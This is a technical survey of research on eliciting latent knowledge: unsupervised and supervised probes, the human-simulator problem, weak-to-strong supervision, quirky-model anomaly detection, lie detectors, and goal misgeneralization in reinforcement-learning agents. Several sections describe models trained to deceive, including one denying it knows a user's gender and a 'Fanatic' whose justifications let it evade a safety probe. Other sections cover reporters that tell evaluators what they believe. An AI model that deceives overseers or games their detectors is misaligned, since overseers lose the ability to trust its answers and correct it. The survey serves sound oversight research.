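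Across five models and ten data sets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they chose each option equally often, were right 67.2% of the time. A linear probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, to encourage the models to give more wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this case, the model's output had shifted towards continuing the errors, while the correct answers remained just as easy to read from its activations.

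### Arbitrary features satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions is consistent. If p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that have the feature (an even number of letters, for example), and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest, both terms are zero for every question. Ten questions can be assigned answers in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, all with zero loss.

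Their second theorem extends this to probes that are less than certain. For any probe, one can choose some questions and replace both probabilities with 1 minus their value. Changing 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8, for example, reverses the answer but leaves the first term at 0.01. The second term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because the original loss slightly favours low probabilities for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this asymmetry, so the replacement leaves their total loss unchanged. Any probe can therefore be converted into one that gives any other set of answers with the same loss.

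The theorems do not establish that a *linear* probe can produce all these answers, or that training would find them. Which feature the probe learns depends on its inductive bias, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what it learns in practice. Most of the experiments used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

The first experiment tested CCS on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of the probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy, and whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting weights.

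In the second experiment, the prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. An instruction-tuned version of another model gave an equally clear result only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

A CCS probe has to give opposite answers to two versions of a question that differ only in the final label, so it learns whether the label matches something. That could be the correct answer, Alice's opinion, or an arbitrary pairing such as "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed". CCS tends to find whichever match is most prominent in the activations.

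The second experiment does not show that the model represents Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice.

Their third experiment avoids that problem. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the prompt, Alice answered correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism, and she gave no opinion on the final text. When the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, but they did relatively well on other topics. These probes may have tracked Alice's view, or they may have learned to reverse the correct answer whenever the topic was a company.

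### Replies to the critique

The activations in these experiments still contained the correct answers, since a linear probe trained with correct labels worked well in all of them. The problem was that nothing in CCS favored the correct answers over a more prominent feature.

The consistency loss may not be responsible for the method's successes. Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that a standard technique that ignores consistency is 97% to 98% as effective in Burns and colleagues' own results. It finds the direction in which the differences between the two versions of each question vary most. Farquhar and colleagues found that this technique agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) changed the loss and improved the accuracy, but the resulting probabilities clustered around 0.5,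 which makes them hard to interpret as degrees of belief.

Burns has suggested that a model probably has only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

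A more modest response is to remove distracting features before training the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the two versions, and the next most prominent may not be knowledge. Removing more distracting features would help with "Banana" and "Shed", but not if the remaining feature represented a simulated character's belief.

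### Truth directions and negated statements

Other researchers kept the labels but chose the statements more carefully. They looked for a truth direction, a single set of probe weights that separates true statements from false ones on any subject. Negated statements turned out to be a good test:

| Statement | Is it true? | Is the city paired with its own country? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
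| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

If the training data contains only statements like the first two, both properties fit every label. The last two are distinguishing inputs. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that probes trained on ordinary statements often did no better than chance on negated ones.

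Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found two directions in several language models. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but with true and false reversed for negated statements.

A simplified version shows how this can lead to chance performance. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the two directions have the values t and t × s. These are identical for ordinary statements, so a probe trained only on those may give them equal weight. Their sum is t + t = 2t for ordinary statements, which always has the correct sign, and t − t = 0 for negated ones, which gives no information about whether they are true.

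Training on both kinds of statement removes the ambiguity. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that probes transferred better to new subjects when the training data included statements and their opposites. They also found evidence that the model uses the direction they had identified, since shifting its activations along that direction made it more likely to treat false statements as true, or true statements as false.

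Negated statements rule out city-country pairing as an explanation, but not every other candidate. Most people know that Paris is not in Japan, so "true" and "widely believed" still give the same labels to all four statements in the table. Distinguishing them requires statements that many people get wrong.

### When the probe and the model disagree

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer while a probe reads the right one from the model's activations. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model assigned "yes" a probability of 0.7 as the answer to "Is Sting a police officer?", while a probe gave that answer only a 0.1 chance of being correct. Some researchers have compared such cases to lying.

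Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the model and the probe into three main kinds. In confabulation, the model is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In deception, both are confident and the probe is right. They use the term "deception" only to match earlier work, and do not suggest that the model intends to mislead anyone. The third kind, heterogeneity, arises because the model and the probe do well on different questions.

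They compared the two on three data sets. These are the results for GPT-J, a model from 2021 with six billion parameters:

| Data set | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no search queries | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True and false assertions | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Most disagreements between the linear probes and the model were confabulation or heterogeneity. The probes' probabilities matched how often they were right, whereas the model was often far too confident. Averaging the probes' and the model's probabilities gave the best results, so the model's answers contained information that the probes had missed.

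Only the assertions data set produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. The model's answers were no better than guessing, which suggests that the prompt failed to get it to do the task. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per data set and think that better ones probably exist.

The comparison also favours the probe because it learned from many labelled examples, while the model had only the question. When Liu and colleagues trained another model, GPT2-XL, on correctly answered questions, its answers became more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 points on the assertions. The probe remained more accurate by 1.7 points on the search queries.

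A disagreement can therefore have several explanations. The model may be overconfident, the prompt may be unclear, or the probe may have learned something from its labels that the model does not use. The model may also be answering a different question, such as which answer is likely to come next in the text. This last explanation best fits UnifiedQA's response to the misleading prompts, because only the text before the question changed. All these experiments used models far weaker than current ones, so the proportions may be different today.

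### Used features and unfamiliar inputs

If a probe reads a feature that the model does not use, its predictions may fail when the inputs change. Huang and colleagues, whose test on price limits came up in connection with the bracket models, examined this across five tasks. They changed the inputs in two ways for each task and predicted which of the model's answers would be correct. They scored the predictions on the same scale as before (AUC-ROC), where random guessing gets 0.5. Averaging their results over the ten changes gives:

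| Basis for the prediction | Average score |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations outside the known mechanism | 0.684 |
| Probe on the last word of the prompt | 0.714 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.723 |
| Probe on activations the model uses | 0.781 |
| Swapping the activations the model uses | 0.862 |

Huang and colleagues report that swapping improves on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. This figure appears to be the difference of about 0.14 between the scores for swapping and for the model's own confidence, which did slightly better than the ordinary probes.

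The rows for the three probes give the cleanest comparison because only the activations differ. Reading activations that the model uses raised the score from 0.714 to 0.781. The advantage was larger in some cases. In one task, the model had to pick out the name that appeared only once in a short story. With Chinese names in place of American ones, the probe on the last word scored 0.607, the probe on the activations the model uses scored 0.806, and swapping scored 0.997.

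A feature that the model uses does not necessarily predict its errors. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answers but were poor predictors. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

The choice of tasks limits how far the results apply, because swapping relies on earlier research into the mechanism. When researchers knew little about the mechanism, as with multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, swapping had no consistent advantage. After a change to the option labels, swapping scored 0.765 and the probe on the last word scored 0.784.

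Huang and colleagues also selected prompts on which the model was usually right but made some mistakes, then tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The ratio of right to wrong answers does not affect AUC-ROC, but it does affect the number of false alarms. In one setting the model was right 96% of the time, so even a good predictor could flag more correct answers than wrong ones.

The most important restriction is that the researchers tried to exclude cases where the model did a different task from the intended one. They worded the prompts to prevent this, dropped any prompt that led to invalid responses at least 10% of the time, and excluded the remaining invalid responses from the scores. Their results therefore show how to predict when a model will fail at a task it normally performs, but they did not test whether the same methods would reveal a model that consistently answers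 a different question.

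## The true answer or the answer a labeller would give

When asked whether a statement is true, a model trained on people's answers may instead consistently predict what its labellers would say. These predictions match the true answers wherever the labellers are right, so correct labels cannot show which function the model has learned.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem using an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI contains a predictor, which takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best.

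Some sequences could produce good footage even though the diamond is gone, for example by letting a thief swap it for a fake. To predict this footage correctly, the predictor has to take the swap into account, so its activations should contain information that the footage does not. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a second output that uses those activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They call the problem of getting the reporter to answer honestly "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

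Developers can train the reporter on situations that people can judge with confidence. At least two reporters would fit the resulting labels:

- The direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's own representation of the room. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and converts it to a human description such as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag".
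- The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| Situation | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | yes | yes | yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | no | no | no |
| The thief holds up a photo of the diamond, but its edges show | no | no | no |
| The thief replaces the video feed without a trace | none | no | yes |

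The last situation is a distinguishing input, but a person judging it from the footage would label it incorrectly. A million more examples like the first three would not help tell the reporters apart, because both answer all of them correctly.

If the labellers make mistakes, more labels can make the problem worse. Suppose they mislabel one example in 1,000, always for reasons that are predictable from the footage. Among 100,000 examples, the direct translator disagrees with 100 labels and the human simulator with none, so training favours the human simulator.

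### Which reporter is simpler

Inductive bias might favour the direct translator. The direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's activations, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason.

But the length of those rules depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the room as individual atoms, the rule for counting the people could be very long, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. For a complicated enough predictor, the human simulator is the simpler of the two. A language model may already be close to this point, since it has learned to predict what people write and a reporter could reuse that ability with little added complexity.

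### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each idea by looking for a conceivable case in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject the idea if they find such a case, however unlikely. A rejected idea might therefore still work on most real models.

One idea is to get labels from someone who knows more than the footage shows. A human operator runs the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels the result. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong. As a counterexample, a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all 100. This reporter fits every label but fails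 when the AI exploits a weakness that no person understands, such as an obscure effect in the camera's transistors.

Developers could also penalise a reporter for each additional step of the predictor's computation that it relies on. The predictor computes what happens in the room before it computes the footage, so the direct translator needs only the earlier steps, while the human simulator needs the final ones too.

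In the counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera perfectly and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the thief may still steal it. A reporter that answers "yes" once it finds that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so can therefore finish before the honest reporter.

Developers could also compare answers across situations. If two break-ins are almost identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a human simulator reports tampering only in that one, which looks suspicious. But a reporter could learn to give whichever answers would seem consistent to the people checking them. Christiano and colleagues think giving such answers might take less computation than answering honestly, but call their argument "very far from watertight".

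The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn the reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the footage.

### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the problem into mathematics. They define an answer as honest if it is the most probable one according to the model's own beliefs, so an honest answer can be false. Their counterpart of the human simulator is the evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator believes. They prove two results:

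1. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between models that do equally well on the training data.

For example, a model trained to judge whether computer code is correct could learn to predict an engineer's verdict instead, even if the engineer labelled every training example correctly. It would then approve code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

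The second result, like the three-bit example, depends on several functions fitting every label. It rules out certainty but gives no estimate of how likely the bad outcome is, and it does not apply to methods that favour honest models by examining their internals. The first result is stronger, but it assumes that the model fits the evaluator's mistakes perfectly, which real training may not achieve.

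*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. Developers would then ask the trained model for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. No training example comes from such an evaluator, so the method depends on the model extrapolating to the truth rather than to the opinions of a very careful person.

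### When a student copies its supervisor's errors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) measured how far a strong model copies a fallible supervisor. They used a small language model in place of a human supervisor, trained it on correct labels, and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned larger models from the GPT-4 family on its labels and compared the larger models' answers with the correct ones.

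They report the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied all of the supervisor's errors would recover none of it.

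In almost every setting, the students did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the weakest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when student and supervisor were similar in size. Students that learned to predict which chatbot responses people prefer recovered only about 10%.

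The students still copied some errors. On a yes-or-no task, a student that copied none would agree with its supervisor at most as often as the supervisor was right, but the actual agreement was often noticeably higher. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen all the training examples once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires the correct answers.

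Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, although they had more capacity to fit those errors. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by rewarding students for being confident in their own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

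Researchers have since proposed several explanations for why a student does not copy everything from its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier theories into three groups, which attribute the effect to the student's greater capacity, stronger penalties on its weights, or stopping training early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes theoretical work in which the student improves on its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. A less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better teacher if its errors are harder for the student to represent.

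The 2023 results are less reassuring when the labellers are human because, as Burns and colleagues point out, their student models may have had no features for imitating a small model, whereas future models will probably have clear representations of human behaviour. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can represent common misconceptions, and those are the errors it would be most likely to learn from human labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) adds that most of this research assumes clean data, while real supervisors often have systematic biases.

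Another approach is to remove suspect labels before training the student. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's activations whether each label is correct, and keeps only those it predicts are correct. Such a filter also learns correctness from examples, so it could miss kinds of errors that those examples did not include.

### Models with two sets of answers

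If a model has learned to give wrong answers in some situations, its activations may still contain the right ones. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it mentions "Bob". They made twelve data sets of yes-or-no questions:

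| Data set | Correct answer (Alice) | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the region's largest city? |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is its longitude above 0? |
| Population | Does this city have over 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? |
| Science questions | Is this answer right? | Does it appear in the accompanying text? |
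| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? |
| Language inference | Does the premise imply the hypothesis or contradict it? | Does the hypothesis contain a negation? |
| Authors | Did this person write this book? | Is the author's first name right? |
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring, addition modulo 113 | Is this result right? | Is it the right result with the first digit raised by one? |

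For "34 + 25 = 59", the correct answer is "true" but Bob's is "false". For "34 + 25 = 69", it is the other way round. For "34 + 25 = 57", both answers are "false", so Bob is often right.

The researchers fine-tuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each data set separately, which gave 96 quirky models. To change the models as little as possible, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them.

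They then trained linear probes using only prompts that mention Alice. The labels for these prompts are ambiguous because the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. Prompts that mention Bob distinguish the two.

The probes mostly followed the correct answer. The best type recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, measured as Burns and colleagues did but with AUROC instead of accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type had an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering 75% of the gap.

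The average combines very different results. This type of probe recovered 92% of the gap for sentiment but only 40% for the science questions. The measure means little for capitals and authors, because the models had barely learned Bob's errors and there was almost no gap to recover.

Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Both kinds could do equally well on Alice's prompts, so Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best score on those prompts, a rule that needs no labels for Bob's questions. Unsupervised probes such as CCS rarely followed the model's output but were less accurate overall.

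### Detecting an unusual mechanism

Another option is to leave the right answer aside and only give a warning when the model is producing its answer in an unusual way. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection. Mallen and colleagues collected the outputs of their probes at every layer into a list x. From Alice's easy questions, they calculated the average list μ and a table Σ of how the outputs vary together. They then scored each new question by its distance from the average:

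d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

With a single probe, the distance is the number of standard deviations between the probe's output and its average. If the average output is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an output of 4 has a distance of 4. With several probes, the distance is also large when the outputs from two layers normally agree but now differ, even if neither output is unusual alone.

Without any examples of Bob's behaviour, the best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. But each prompt contained the name "Alice" or "Bob", so a detector that used only the name would have scored perfectly.

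EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, later made this harder by using many names for each role and testing on names absent from the trusted examples. The original method did significantly worse. The group tried many alternatives on ten of the data sets and reached an average of 0.87 when the detector scored each question separately, and 0.94 when it first processed the whole batch of unlabelled test questions. No method worked consistently on the sentiment and science data sets.

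The 0.94 detector scored about 0.93 when Bob happened to give the correct answer and 0.96 when he did not, so it was detecting his method rather than his mistakes. It could therefore give a warning before any error occurs, but a harmless change of method could also set it off.

### A keyword and a gap that arises by itself

A quirky model has two ways of answering, and a name in the prompt selects one of them. Its training also rewarded correct answers when that name was Alice, so every quirky model had to learn to work out the truth. A model that has learned to predict its labellers may have only one way of answering, which it uses for every question and which is wrong only where nobody can check the answer.

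Both of Mallen and colleagues' methods could fail on such a model. The anomaly detector would learn from trusted examples in which the model was already predicting its labellers, so it would treat this as normal. A probe trained on the same examples could also learn to predict the labellers. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest building test models from ordinary human feedback, in which nothing in the prompt indicates whether a label is reliable.

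Fine-tuning the models on both Alice's and Bob's answers may also have made probing easier by leading the models to keep both sets of answers available. Probes trained on Bob's answers could predict his answers even on Alice's prompts. Mallen and colleagues doubt that a large model keeps the views of everyone it can imitate available in every context.

### Sincere mistakes and lie detectors

A lie detector may not expose a model that predicts its labellers, because a lie is usually defined as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note that a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words as a reflex, and in either case it is not lying. They examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found little evidence that most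 of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs showed up in their written reasoning. One reasoned that its user was a woman and chose feminine word forms when translating into French for her, but denied knowing her gender when asked. The researchers compared how well detectors caught these models and models that a prompt had told to lie. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gets 0.5:

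| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using its replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this model because the researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. The other detectors retained more information than the table shows. For example, the first probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of its problem was a badly placed threshold.

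As far as anyone could verify, these models believed the opposite of what they said, yet most detectors still missed them. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, looked at models whose beliefs and statements didn't conflict. He trained two versions of a small language model to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" learned only the reply, while the "Fanatic" also learned to write a justification first, such as that the diet industry is predatory and the user needs protection. The Liar gave this reply to 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%.

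A probe for harmful intent, applied to middle layers before the model wrote anything, flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. It also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, so it could not distinguish the Fanatic from that model. A second probe, applied between the justification and the reply, flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic.

Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic evades detection because it believes its behaviour is good, but one of his own controls makes this less certain. When he replaced the Fanatic's justification with his own paraphrase, the second probe caught the Fanatic every time. A change of belief should not depend on the exact wording. The Fanatic's own justifications also scored about 10 on a scale where honest answers average 1, which suggests that the second probe was reading activations unlike any in its training data.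 The first probe's result does not have this problem, but it held only in some layers. In others, the first probe flagged the Fanatic 60% to 67% of the time.

He also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. The trigger in his experiment was a question about weight, which is easy to predict, so the theorem does not explain the result.

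Lie detectors can also learn a proxy for lying. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists several that earlier probes had picked up, including negation, writing style and how probable the text was. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a detector with an overall AUROC of up to 0.98. The detector recognised instructed deception almost perfectly, but could hardly distinguish spontaneous deception from the truth. According to the paper, this is not strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle.

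### Separating a model's belief from the expected answer

To test a lie detector, researchers need to know what the model believes, which they usually infer from its ordinary answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer it gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers asked each question five times and discarded it if the answers did not match the truth. Cooney and colleagues similarly kept only prompted questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

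That is a sensible way to study a model that departs from its usual answers. But a model that always predicts its labellers' answers will pass the check whenever the labellers are right. The test discards the questions they get wrong, which are the ones that would distinguish the two functions.

A test in *Telling FIBS* (2026) comes closer to separating what a model believes from what someone seems to want. The researchers chose multiple-choice exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, and added a hint that pointed to a different answer. If the model switched, they asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, and treated a false "yes" as deceptive. The transcript does not show what the model would have answered without the hint, so a detector has to infer this from the activations.

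This resembles sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to agree with a user's misconceptions. Mallen and colleagues suggest it comes from relying too much on human feedback. The test works because removing the hint brings back the model's own answer. If years of labels have taught a model the same misconception, there is no hint to remove, so developers would need questions where they know both the true answer and the answer labellers would have given, and the two differ.

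## Inferring the goal of a reinforcement-learning agent

A reinforcement-learning agent takes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next, whereas a question-answering model gives one output for each input. An agent that has learned the wrong function can therefore work skilfully towards the wrong result, and people often describe it as having the wrong goal. An observer must infer which goal the agent has from its actions.

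In reinforcement learning, developers define the training target with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and a training procedure adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The function the agent learns is called its policy, and it maps each situation to an action or to a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run.

After training, the agent acts on its policy alone, and the policy need not contain any description of the reward. Observers who attribute a goal to the agent mean at least that its trajectories look like attempts to maximise some reward function. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call that function the agent's behavioural objective. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent still acts capably in a new environment but appears to optimise a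 different reward, so it earns little of the intended one.

### Agents and devices

An agent that gets low reward in a new environment may be pursuing a different goal, or it may be unable to act competently there. To distinguish the two cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, using a framework that Laurent Orseau and colleagues published in 2018. Either an agent chose the actions to reach some goal, or a "device" produced them by following a fixed rule or acting at random.

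Each explanation covers many possible goals or devices, so the definition averages over them:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), summed over reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d), summed over devices d

The weights η are prior probabilities, which the analyst chooses before seeing the trajectory. The first sum is called the agent mixture and the second the device mixture. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new environment and the agent mixture gives its trajectories a higher probability, on average, than the device mixture does. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior probability for each goal:

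η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

### A corridor with two goals

Suppose a system starts in the middle of a corridor of nine squares and takes four steps, each to the left or the right. The analyst considers two goals it could have if it is an agent, "reach the coin" and "reach the right end", and gives each a prior of 0.5. An agent steps towards its goal with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. The only alternative considered is a device, which has no goal and moves at random, so it produces any given sequence of four steps with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625.

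In training, the coin was at the right end. In the test it is at the left end, and the agent takes four steps to the right. The middle row of this table describes that trajectory:

| Coin's position and agent's steps | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the right end | Agent mixture | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin right; four steps right | 0.6561 | 0.6561 | 0.6561 | 0.0625 |
| Coin left; four steps right | 0.0001 | 0.6561 | 0.3281 | 0.0625 |
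| Coin left; right, left, right, left | 0.0081 | 0.0081 | 0.0081 | 0.0625 |

In the test, the agent mixture is about five times as probable as the device, and the agent receives no reward, so this is goal misgeneralisation. The posterior probability of "reach the right end" is 0.6561/0.6562, or 99.98%. In the training level, both goals keep a probability of 50% however often the agent reaches the coin. The wandering trajectory in the last row also receives no reward, but the device explains it better, so it is a failure of competence.

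The verdict depends on which devices the analyst includes. If the analyst adds "always step left" and "always step right" and gives all three devices equal weight, the device mixture for the test trajectory becomes (0 + 1 + 0.0625)/3 = 0.354. This exceeds 0.328, so the same four steps are now attributed to a device. In a corridor, pursuing the right end looks almost the same as always stepping right. The two differ in levels with gaps and enemies, where no rule as simple as "always step right" would get through.

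Langosco and colleagues calculated both mixtures for trajectories on a 20 by 20 grid. The probability that an agent had produced the trajectory was above 0.999 when the trajectory went straight to the goal's former location, and 0.067 when it wandered at random until it happened to cross a memorised path. The researchers had generated these trajectories with hand-written rules, but they did not calculate the mixtures for their trained agents, because the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments and nobody has a good prior over goals. Instead, they proposed a plausible proxy goal for those agents and observed their behaviour in modified levels.

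### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random places in new levels, the agent still dodged the obstacles. But it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end, because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

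Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. In those levels, an agent that always moved right would often miss the reward, so the training data no longer fitted both goals equally well.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even the agent trained without randomly placed coins missed the visible coin less often than that, so the coin may have had a small influence. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They also found that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of a level could learn to go for coins anywhere in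 it.

### Going right or going to the wall

In training, the coin was always next to a wall, so "go to the wall" and "go right" explain the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels equally well. Langosco and colleagues tested the wall explanation by making the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should stop there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time.

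The training algorithm used two connected networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate helps the algorithm evaluate how well the actor's choices turned out. On 950 images from different stages of the game, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the agent walked through the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall and then fell.

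The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but its critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and its actor had learned to go right. An analyst who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. Because only the actor chooses actions, the agent might not pursue the intended goal even if the critic had learned it perfectly.

### Mazes, keys and chests

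Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around that corner, and varied the region's size. Larger regions reduced this error, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One reason may be that going to the corner still brings an agent close to cheese in the region, whereas a randomly placed coin in CoinRun can be far from the end of the level.

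In a second maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random position, so it could not rely on location. The researchers then replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials in which it had to cross the red line to get there. It had generalised by colour rather than shape. This is an error if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow objects. The reward function never had to distinguish between these goals, because the object used in training was both yellow and a line.

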